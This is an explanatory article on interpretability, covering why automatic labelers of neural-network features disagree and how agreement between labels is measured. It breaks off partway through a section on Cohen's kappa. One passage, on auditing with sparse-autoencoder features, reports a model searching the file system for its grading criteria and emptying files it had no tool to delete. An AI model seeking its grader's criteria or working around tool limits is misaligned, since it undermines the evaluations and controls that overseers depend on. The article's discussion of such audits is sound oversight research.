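# What disagreement among automatic feature-labeling methods reveals

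## What is a feature label, and why might two labelers disagree?

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary words, of what one small part of a neural network responds to, such as "Arabic script" or "misspelled words". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by examining their internal workings, use these labels to look up what a model represents. A large model has too many parts for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels. The model or method that writes a label is the labeler. Two labelers often describe the same part differently, which may be because of the part itself, the labelers, or only the choice of words.

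### Neurons, features and polysemanticity

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. A neuron produces one number for each token, called its activation, and is active when that number is high. Some neurons are roughly monosemantic, meaning they respond to one kind of input, while others are polysemantic, meaning they are active on two or more unrelated kinds. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

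The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes these directions as almost, but not exactly, at right angles. One neuron therefore contributes to many directions and responds to unrelated inputs.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that directions at right angles still produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues show another way this can happen with a toy calculation. Their model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common patterns, A to D. The patterns never occur together, and each calls for a different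 next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on two patterns.

Since neurons make awkward units, researchers look for better ones. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In symbols, if $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations for one token, then

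$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. The dictionaries are big. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. From here on, "feature" covers both kinds of unit: a neuron, or a direction in the network's activations that gives one number for each input or token.

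*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes many SAE features as substantially more monosemantic than individual neurons. For example, one feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. But not all SAE features are like this, and nothing in the training objective guarantees that a given feature matches one human concept.

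### From activations to a label

Most labels come from the same three-step pipeline. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a widely used open-source version of it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

To label features, researchers first run the model over a large body of text (or images, for vision models) and record where each feature is active. The texts or images that activate a feature are called its activating examples, and texts are usually cut down to short snippets. The choice of text matters because a labeler has nothing to describe if a feature never fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, and in their SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of the features never fired. On a collection closer to the model's training data, that share fell to 1%.

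Next the labeler receives a selection of the snippets and writes the label. Paulo and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3.1 70b forty snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths listed underneath. For one feature the snippets included "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the resulting label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They put the cost of labeling a million features this way at $200. (Other labelers run experiments on the feature, or look at its effect on the model's output.)

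The last step is to score the label. A second model, the scorer, is given the label but not the activations, and it tries to predict where the feature is active. It does this either token by token, which researchers call simulation, or by answering simpler yes-or-no questions. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

Many researchers see the output of this pipeline on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the activating examples the site stores for one SAE on the small language model GPT-2. Each example is a window of 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. A person or model reading such a window sees eight tokens on either side of the peak, which may be too few to tell a contract from a newspaper story about a contract. The labels can also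 be less independent than they look. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a study of language models that grade summaries, looked up Neuronpedia's labels for 140 features. Of these, 113 had a label, and the same small model had written every label from the top-activating examples.

### One feature, three labels

In a hypothetical but typical case, a feature is active on the snippets "either party may terminate this agreement", "the party seeking damages must show" and "written notice to the other party". One labeler calls it "legal documents", another "the word 'party'", and a third "formal writing".

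All three labels fit the snippets, but they make different predictions about other text. An invitation to a birthday party should activate the feature only if the second label is right. A clause in a lease that never mentions a party should activate it under the first and third labels, and a stiff letter of condolence should activate it only under the third. Because these predictions conflict, at least two of the labels must be wrong or incomplete. The conflict alone doesn't show why the labels differ, and there are four possible causes.

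The feature may have several meanings. Perhaps it is active on "party" in every sense, birthdays included, and also on contract clauses that lack the word. "Legal documents" and "the word 'party'" would then each correctly describe one part of its behaviour. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which introduces a labeler that can return several descriptions per feature, shows a feature in the language model GPT-2 XL with three: one about quantities and time periods, one about personal experiences or opinions, and one about indefinite articles. A labeler that must return a single phrase has to omit some of these meanings or find a phrase broad enough to cover them all. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on a labeler that tests its own hypotheses, criticises the usual single-pass methods for this.

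Labelers may also disagree about a feature that has one clear meaning, such as "party" in its legal sense, because each gets it wrong in a different way. One labeler tends to name topics where another names words. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *DECODE* that different labelers "encode different priors and linguistic biases", so their labels for the same feature often contradict each other.

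Labelers also work from different evidence, which can matter as much as habit. Paulo and colleagues found that a labeler shown only the strongest activating examples tends to write a concise, specific label that misses the feature's weaker activity. Examples from the whole range of strengths can instead lead to a label too broad to mean much, as seems to have happened with "formal writing". Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active, so a labeler shown only the weak examples might reasonably not mention Arabic.

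The random choice of examples also matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew activating examples and measured how exclusively a feature's high activations belong to the concept in its label. The choice of examples accounted for 67% of the variance in that score on one model and 62% on another. This is evidence about scores rather than the wording of labels, but it shows how different one feature can look from sample to sample.

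*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two cases in which the labeler seems to be at fault. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, while the paper's own labeler named the programming language Dart. Texts generated from the Dart label activated the feature strongly, but texts generated from the Neuronpedia label did not activate it at all. For a second feature, Neuronpedia's label was "third-person singular verbs", and the new labeler's was the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts generated from the older label again failed to activate the feature. These are showcase examples from a paper that promotes one of the two labelers, so they establish that such errors happen but give little evidence of how often.

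A third possibility is that the feature is too poorly defined to have a good label. The activating examples may share no coherent pattern, in which case each labeler will describe a coincidence in the snippets it received, and different snippets will lead to different labels. Or the examples may share a pattern, but the feature's boundary with another feature may be arbitrary. Kim and colleagues describe a feature in Google's model Gemma-2-9b that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activates a separate feature. An expert who compared the two features judged that they split one pattern at a point with no conceptual significance.

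I find that example awkward because the labels for the two features were accurate when read one at a time.

Labelers could agree completely about both features and the fault would still be there, so agreement doesn't rule out a poorly defined feature, though disagreement can point to one.

Finally, the labels may mean the same thing in different words. If the first labeler had written "legal documents" and another "contracts and court filings", the labels would share almost no words, though a lawyer would see almost no difference in meaning. Some cases are less clear. If every formal text that activates the invented feature happens to be a legal one, "formal writing" and "legal documents" differ more in breadth than in subject.

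These causes can work together. Suppose the feature does have two meanings, and one labeler happens to receive mostly contracts while another receives mostly birthday invitations. The labelers disagree because they saw different snippets, but the snippets could differ in this way only because the feature has two meanings. Giving both labelers the same snippets might make their labels match, but that would hide the second meaning.

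### Why there is no answer key

People can rarely check a feature's label the way they can check the label "dog" on a photograph, by looking. An SAE learns a dictionary of unnamed features from the activations alone, and people have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Researchers know the true features only in toy models, where they put the features in themselves.

Labels for some features in real models can be checked fairly directly. Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, so Bricken and colleagues could compute how likely each token was to be Arabic and compare the result with the feature's activity. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation was 0.74. They chose such features because they were easy to check, and they note that a feature for text about fantasy games could not be tested so simply. The right words may not exist for some features. *Language models can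 explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 OpenAI paper that introduced this style of automatic labeling, warns that a neuron might represent a single concept that humans don't understand or have words for.

People can still read the activating examples and judge for themselves, but studies that rely on manual inspection often cover around a hundred features. Kim and colleagues report that a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144. A correct account of when a feature is active also doesn't establish what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A labeler that uses inputs and one that uses outputs could disagree about this feature without either being wrong.

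Disagreement between labelers matters in practice because people who audit models act on the labels. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes sampling transcripts from the model's training and flagging those on which selected SAE features, representing concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, were unusually active. The auditors discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

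Some conclusions depend on a feature's name more than others. A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged a transcript in which the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. A reviewer can see that search in the transcript, whatever the feature responds to. In another episode, the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic took the feature's activity as a sign that the model represented the act as morally wrong, an interpretation that depends much more on the name being right.

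If a second labeler gives the guilt feature a different name, an auditor needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the two names are paraphrases, the auditor can carry on. If one labeler erred, a better label fixes the problem and the feature remains usable. If the feature has several meanings, each alarm is ambiguous until someone checks which meaning triggered it. If the feature is poorly defined, new labels won't help, and Kim and colleagues recommend retraining the SAE or filtering the feature out. Arbitrary boundaries can also cause an auditor to miss problems, since a deception feature with arbitrary exceptions would fail to activate on some of the deception it seems to cover.

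## How do the different kinds of labeler arrive at a name?

Labelers differ in the evidence they start from, the words they may use and their rule for choosing among those words. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) compare labelers for image models and find that each uses its own criterion for a good label. Two labelers can therefore give the same feature different names even when each does well by its own criterion. Much of this work began with image models, and several of the methods below label features only in those models.

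### Matching activations to a list of words

Early automatic labelers needed people to annotate the evidence. Network Dissection, from 2017, uses images in which annotators marked every pixel with the concepts it shows, so it can only give a neuron a name that the annotators used. It takes the regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and finds the concept whose marked regions overlap with them most. If the overlap exceeds 4% of the combined area, the neuron gets that concept's name.

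*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for annotation by using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) in one shared space. CLIP is trained to move each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions, so the similarity between the embeddings of an image and a word measures how well the word fits the image.

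CLIP-Dissect takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word matches each image. The network under study then processes the same images, and CLIP-Dissect records a neuron's average activation on each. It labels the neuron with the word whose scores best match those activations.

The definition of "best match" makes a large difference. Plain cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers does poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a measure called SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information). For neuron $k$ and word $t$ it is

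$$\sum_{x}\log\big[1+p(x\in B_k)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big]\;-\;\lambda\log\sum_{j\in C}\prod_{x}\big[1+p(x\in B_j)\,(p(t\mid x)-1)\big]$$

Here $x$ runs over the images, and $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$, among the words on the list, for image $x$. $B_k$ is the set of images that show what neuron $k$ detects, $C$ is the set of neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 1. Nobody knows which images belong in $B_k$, so the method estimates this from their activation rank. The probability $p(x\in B_k)$ falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others.

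An image with probability zero adds log 1, or zero, to the first sum, so only the top hundred images affect it. The sum is higher for words that fit more of those images. One image that doesn't fit at all lowers a word's score by a limited amount (log 0.03, or about −3.5, for the hundredth image), so it doesn't rule the word out. The subtracted term is large for words that suit the top images of many neurons in the layer, so it penalises vague words like "object".

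The result is always a single entry from the list, even when a neuron is active on both cats and cars or has no clear pattern. Averaging the activation over the whole image also discards where the neuron responded, which makes simple patterns such as textures harder to name. The labels are also limited by what CLIP has learned, which may not include much about specialised material such as astronomical images.

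A labeler that uses CLIP can also name a concept that appears in none of the images. Oikarinen and Weng's method named the right breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds, using a collection with no pictures of dogs. A labeler that describes the top images could hardly do that, since none of them shows a dog.

A shorter route uses no images. If an SAE decomposes CLIP's embeddings, each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ lies in the same space as the embedding $\mathbf{e}_w$ of every word $w$, and the feature can take the name of the nearest word:

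$$\text{label}_i=\arg\max_w \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_w}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_w\rVert}$$

This takes little compute, but it always produces a nearest word, however far away that word is. The method also assumes that an image feature and the word for it point in roughly the same direction. Earlier work cited in *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this, because most features of SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space were active only on images or only on text.

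Qin and colleagues trained a version of CLIP whose own features are sparse, and they name each feature after the words that activate it most, out of a list of 98,619. Like distance-based methods, this looks up each feature in a dictionary, but it selects words by activation. For most features, the top words and top images matched well. In one exception, the top images show British currency, buildings and food, while the top words are mostly names of cities. Based on the words alone, this feature would be named after a city, but a person looking at the images would write "British".

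### Comparing active with silent examples

The images that activate a feature most strongly usually share more than the thing the feature detects. If a feature detects one breed of dog, its top images also share fur, legs and perhaps a lawn. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, a labeler designed to leave these other shared traits out of the name.

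FALCON crops each strongly activating image to the region that drives the feature. It then uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in a very large caption collection, and splits the captions into words and short phrases. Each word $w$ gets the score

$$\text{Word Score}_w=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{q\in T_i}\max_p C^{w}_{q,p}$$

where $T_i$ is the set of strongly activating images for feature $i$. $C^{w}_{q,p}$ is the similarity between image $q$ and its $p$-th caption if that caption contains $w$, and zero if it doesn't. Words that score above 0.08 go on to the next step.

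FALCON next looks for images on which feature $i$ is weak while the other features in the layer behave much as they do on the active images. Ideally these images share everything with the active ones except what the feature detects. FALCON deletes from the label any word that it also extracts from them. For one feature the candidates were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The weakly activating images also showed white things and dogs, so only the last four words remained. (A komondor is a large dog whose coat hangs in cords.)

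The word "dog" is therefore missing from the label of a feature that detects a kind of dog. A labeler without this step might reasonably produce "white dog", and the two labels would share no words, even though both came from the same images.

FALCON outputs a few words without grammar, so its labels can't express how the words relate. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, add that cropping favours local details over whole scenes. FALCON also leaves most features unlabelled because it requires more than ten strongly activating images per feature, and only about 20% of the features that Kalibhat and colleagues examined had that many. Some of those still had no visible theme, including one that responded to both mushrooms and water towers.

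Text labelers can use the same idea if the prompt includes near misses, which are texts that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. The birthday invitation and the lease clause could serve as near misses for the "party" feature in the previous section. If the feature doesn't activate on one of them, the labeler can reject any label that predicts it would. The label therefore depends on which near misses someone thought to include.

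Texts that don't activate a feature are little help if they are chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues note that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text will seldom contain even the relevant word. They suggest finding harder cases by looking at features with similar directions, but for testing labels rather than writing them.

"Contrastive" has two meanings in this literature. FALCON is contrastive because it compares images that activate a feature with images that don't. The word in CLIP's name (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) refers to its training, which compares matching image-caption pairs with mismatched ones and doesn't involve the feature being labeled. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, but it isn't contrastive in FALCON's sense because it gives no weight in a neuron's example set to images that don't activate the neuron.

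*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, an intermediate case that compares images that activate a neuron with images that don't, but takes its concepts from human labels. For each concept it computes the AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a concept that predicts activation no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. INVERT also tries combinations built with AND, OR and NOT, repeatedly extending the best formulas up to a fixed length. It can therefore label a neuron "cat OR car", which CLIP-Dissect can't, as long as people have labelled both cats and cars in the data.

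However, INVERT can raise the AUC only slightly by adding the second half of that formula. Suppose a neuron is active only on images of cats or cars, and on all of them, and cars make up 1% of the images without cats. "Cat" alone then scores at least 0.99, because every cat image activates the neuron more than the 99% of non-cat images that have no car. Adding "OR car" raises the score by at most 0.01, which a little noise in the human labels could hide.

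### Letting a language model write the label

MILAN, a 2022 method from Hernandez and colleagues, is a bridge between word lists and free writing. Its developers collected descriptions that people had written for the top images of 20,000 neurons and trained a model to imitate them. For a new neuron, MILAN looks at the active regions $M$ of its 15 most activating images and picks the description $s$ that maximises

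$$\log p(s\mid M)-\lambda\log p(s)$$

The first term rewards a description a person would probably give for these regions, and the second penalises one a person might give for any neuron. CLIP-Dissect's measure has the same structure, but MILAN can return a whole phrase. MILAN's weakness is its training data, and Bai and colleagues expect poor labels for images unlike those in it. Oikarinen and Weng found many of MILAN's labels too generic.

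General-purpose language models made that special training unnecessary. OpenAI's 2023 method, by Bills and colleagues, gives GPT-4 a list of each text's tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the pattern. Paulo and colleagues use a prompt that looks more like ordinary text, with double angle brackets around the active tokens. A worked example in the prompt marks the phrases "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" and gives the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

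The instructions in this prompt directly affect disagreement. The labeler must write a short description, need not mention uninformative examples, and may not list possible interpretations. Suppose that thirty of the forty snippets for a feature come from contracts and ten from birthday invitations. The labeler may treat the ten as uninformative, and it is not supposed to offer "contracts" and "birthdays" as alternatives. If the label has only one meaning, that is partly because of the prompt.

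A language model labels a feature by writing a plausible summary of the snippets it receives, whereas CLIP-Dissect and INVERT search for the candidate label with the highest score. The language model can use any words, so it can describe things that no word list covers. But nothing in the writing step checks the summary against the feature, and the choice of snippets can change the summary completely.

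Paulo and colleagues describe one feature that was labeled better from examples across the whole range of activation than from the strongest examples alone, and another that was labeled worse. For the first, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label predicted which snippets activated the feature with 93% accuracy, against 74% for the narrower one. For the second feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which was 89% accurate. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate.

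For image models, a labeler can show the pictures to a language model that accepts images. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, arrange a neuron's top images in a grid and ask OpenAI's GPT-4V what they have in common. GPT-4V tended to refuse when the images had no common theme. To avoid this, Hoang and colleagues first narrow the set to a fixed number of images that are as close to one another as possible in CLIP's space.

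If a neuron has two meanings, this filter is likely to keep one and discard the other. It makes the labels tidier, but it also removes the refusals, which might have helped show that a neuron had several meanings or none.

Bai and colleagues' labeler, Describe-and-Dissect, tests candidate labels by experiment. An image-captioning model describes each top image, along with crops of the most active regions. GPT-3.5 then writes five candidate labels summarising what most of the captions share. For each candidate, an image generator draws ten new pictures, and the network under study processes all fifty. The method chooses the label whose pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original top images.

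The new pictures help to separate what the neuron detects from coincidences in the original collection. If all the sharks in that collection happen to be swimming near the surface, a generated shark in deep water can show whether the surface matters. But the experiment can only choose among the five candidates. Since GPT-3.5 looks for what most captions share, a meaning found in a minority of the images may never become a candidate. (Bai and colleagues also describe a variant that gives a neuron several labels.)

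Agents, which are language models that can run tools, repeat the experiment. They propose a label, test it on new inputs, look at the activations and revise the label. Shaham and colleagues built an agent for image neurons in 2024, and SAGE is one for SAE features. An agent can correct a wrong first guess, which a labeler that uses a single prompt can't. But it finds only what it tests for, so two runs that start from different guesses could end with different labels.

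### Putting a direction into words

Every method so far that uses a language model gives it examples of when the feature is active. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give it the feature itself. Their labeler is a language model that receives a fixed prompt, the same for every feature, and a modification to its own internal activations. At one layer, it adds the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}_s$ of a few tokens in the prompt:

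$$\mathbf{h}'_s=\mathbf{h}_s+\alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of those activations and $\alpha$, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The layers above process the result, and the model writes a label. An untrained model is very bad at this task, so Meng and colleagues trained the upper layers on up to 48,000 pairs of feature and label from Neuronpedia. The trained model's labels then agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of a general sample of features it had not seen, compared with 1.6% before training.

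Some of the disagreements seem to favour SAEVerbalizer's new labels over Neuronpedia's older ones. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", the token that activates the feature most in every example. For another, Neuronpedia has "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and SAEVerbalizer has "lively atmosphere", and the top token is always "lively". Meng and colleagues selected these cases, which means the cases can't establish which labeler is right more often. They do show that the older labels generalise from the texts, while the new ones stay closer to the top token.

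SAEVerbalizer's training data create two problems. It learned from labels that another language model had written from top-activating texts, so its agreement with such labels is not independent confirmation. Meng and colleagues also kept only features whose examples a judge model found coherent. The training data therefore contained few if any features for which "no clear pattern" was the right answer, so SAEVerbalizer will probably give a poorly defined feature a confident name.

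A feature with two meanings may also be a problem. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", the model generated "love of coffee", which describes the mixture well. But if a single direction were active on texts about love and, separately, on texts about coffee, "love of coffee" would be wrong for most of them.

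*SAEExplainer*, developed at the same time, also injects feature directions into a language model, but it is trained on preferences between labels, guided by activations. Both methods describe the direction that a feature adds to the model's activations. When the feature activates depends on the SAE's encoder, a separate set of numbers that is not part of SAEVerbalizer's input.

### What each labeler would call the same feature

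| Labeler | Evidence | Vocabulary | How it picks a label | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Top 100 images | One word from a list | Highest SoftWPMI | Second meanings; position in the image |
| Nearest word embedding | The feature's direction | One word from a list | Highest cosine similarity | Features with no close word |
| FALCON | Cropped top images; similar images with weak activation | Several words from captions | High Word Score, minus words from weak images | True but shared attributes; whole scenes |
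| INVERT | All images, with human labels | Labelled concepts joined by AND, OR, NOT | Highest AUC | Unlabelled concepts; rare second meanings |
| MILAN | Active regions of 15 top images | Free phrase | Likely for these regions, unlikely in general | Images unlike its training set |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions of top images; generated images | Free phrase | Best of five candidates in an experiment | Meanings in a minority of captions |
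| Language-model prompt | Text snippets with marked tokens | Free text | No explicit score | Long contexts; meanings absent from the snippets |
| Agent | Its own tests on new inputs | Free text | Repeated testing and revision | Hypotheses it never tries |
| SAEVerbalizer | The feature's direction | Free text | Training on existing labels | Features with no pattern; separate meanings |

The komondor feature shows what labels to expect when a feature has one meaning. CLIP-Dissect must choose one word from a list, perhaps "dog" or "shaggy", or "komondor" if the list contains it. FALCON gives "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". A language model that receives the images might write "white dogs with corded coats". These labels differ in breadth and detail, but they all fit the same kind of animal.

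One Inception neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If 70 of its top 100 images showed cats and 30 showed cars, CLIP-Dissect would probably label the neuron "cat". Hoang and colleagues' labeler probably would too, because the most similar images are likely to be the cats. Describe-and-Dissect might well do the same, since most of the captions would mention cats.

FALCON's label depends on the proportions of cats and cars. Suppose cars make up 30% of the images and the captions have a similarity of about 0.3 to their images. A word found for all the cars and none of the cats then scores 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, just above the threshold of 0.08. If cars made up only 25%, the word would score 0.075 and the label would leave out the cars. The label may also lose the word "cat" if the weakly activating images include cats seen from behind, leaving something like "whiskers" and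 "headlights".

If INVERT has labels for both cats and cars, it could return "cat OR car". It would then disagree with the other three labelers, which agree with one another, and it would be the only one to find both meanings.

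## How is agreement between two labels measured?

Researchers compare labels by wording, by meaning and by prediction, and the results can conflict. For example, the cat-and-car neuron might receive the labels "cat" and "cat OR car". The wording differs, but the meanings overlap. Both labels predict that the neuron will activate on a picture of a cat, but only "cat OR car" predicts that it will activate on a picture of a car.

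### Similarity of wording and meaning

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of features for which two labelers produce the same string. It involves no judgement, but it counts "legal document" and "legal documents" as a complete disagreement. It works better for labelers that choose from a fixed list, such as CLIP-Dissect, than for labelers that generate free text.

For free text, researchers usually convert each label into an embedding and compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, the same measure that picks the nearest word for a feature's direction. Identical labels score 1. BERTScore is a variant that gives each token its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words, so "party" in "birthday party" differs from "party" in "party to the contract". If one label has token embeddings $\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_m$ and the other has $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_n$,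 BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other label and averages:

$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i\cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Both measures give higher scores to labels that share a topic, even if the labels make different predictions. *NeuronScope* (2026), which introduces a labeler made of several cooperating language models, compares its labels with an earlier method's on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For one neuron, the earlier method's label is about names of specific places in the United States, while NeuronScope's covers towns and cities anywhere in the world, in any language. An embedding model would probably rate these labels as close because both are about place names, but only NeuronScope's label predicts that the neuron will activate on a mention of Osaka.

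Labels can also look very different and predict nearly the same activations. In an example from *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary labeler described a feature in a long sentence about the sequence 54 as a year, a time or a number "frequently associated with events", while the paper's own labeler wrote only a rule that matches the string "54". A reader who ignores the commentary in the long label would expect the feature to be active on the same texts under either label.

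Meaning and function can differ in image models too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare two neurons' concepts, and warns that a high value needn't mean the neurons have the same function. For example, a zebra's stripes and a striped boarfish's stripes are similar in meaning, but a model may use them very differently to tell the two animals apart.

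### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can recognise paraphrases that share no words, so some researchers use one to rate how similar two labels are. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to label features from their directions and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the models' labels with Neuronpedia's. It rated each pair from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (the same or highly similar), and Li and colleagues converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

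The prompt includes an example of each rating. "Dogs and cats" against "farm animals" gets a 2, and "jazz musicians and concerts" against "music" gets a 4. The second pair gets a 4 even though a feature labeled "music" should be active on an opera review and one with the jazz label should not, which shows that the scale measures closeness of topic.

To check the judge, Li and colleagues gave a person 100 comparisons, each between two new labels and their reference labels. The person chose the better new label or called a tie. The judge's scores matched the person's answer in 64 cases and implied the opposite preference in 3. With partial credit for near misses, agreement was 81.25%. This is decent evidence that the judge ranks labels much as a person would, though it comes from a single annotator.

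Labels that the judge rates higher can still be worse at predicting activations. Li and colleagues tested two simple labelers. One copied the label of the most similar feature in the training data, and the other, SelfIE, inserted the feature's direction into an untrained model and kept the best of five attempts. The copied labels were closer to Neuronpedia's, scoring 58.5 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 40.1 for SelfIE. But SelfIE's labels predicted activations better, with an average correlation of 0.364, compared with 0.337 for the copied labels.

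Li and colleagues' trained labeler reached a similarity of 76.2 to Neuronpedia's reference labels and a correlation of 0.451. The reference labels themselves had a correlation of 0.433, so a new label can differ from the reference and be at least as accurate.

There is some evidence that judges' ratings reflect the features as well as the wording of their labels. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for more consistent SAEs, pairs features from two separately trained SAEs and has GPT-4.1 rate how similar their labels are from 1 to 10. Pairs with dissimilar directions typically had different labels and low ratings. This evidence consists of representative examples, so it shows a tendency but not how reliable any one rating is.

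### Comparing predictions

Functional agreement is the extent to which two labels predict activity on the same texts. Measuring it requires treating a label as the set of strings it picks out, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) do in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. "Years between 2000 and 2003" picks out "2000", "2001" and so on, as well as phrases like "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so they approximate it with a finite sample.

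Huang and colleagues compare labels with neurons, but the same sets allow a comparison of two labels. If $A$ and $B$ are the test texts on which the two labels predict activity, one simple measure is their overlap:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

One of their examples shows how much a small difference in wording can matter. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The correct label, "year 2000", has almost the same wording, but the sets {2000, 2001} and {2000} overlap by only half.

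Randomly chosen texts would rarely show the difference. If 1% of texts mention 2001, five random texts have about a 5% chance of including one that does. Huang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence containing each. A fair comparison of two labels would use sentences generated from both, because sentences generated from the narrower label alone would all fit the broader label too.

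The main weakness of functional agreement is that someone has to decide which texts a label covers. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the end years. In a user study by Boggust and colleagues, participants wrote phrases they expected to activate a feature. One label mentioned times "in the 'p.m.' format", which a participant took to mean any time in the evening. The participant left out "p.m.", which the feature required. Two readers can therefore make different predictions from the same label, and a functional measure would count the difference as disagreement.

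### Agreement by chance

Most features are inactive on most text, so two labels can agree nearly all the time because both predict inactivity. Suppose that "legal documents" and "the word 'party'" each predict activity on 20 of 1,000 random snippets, and only two snippets are in both sets. The labels disagree on 36 snippets and agree on the other 964, so their agreement is 96.4% even though they predict activity on almost entirely different snippets.

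Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if the two sets of predictions were independent:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

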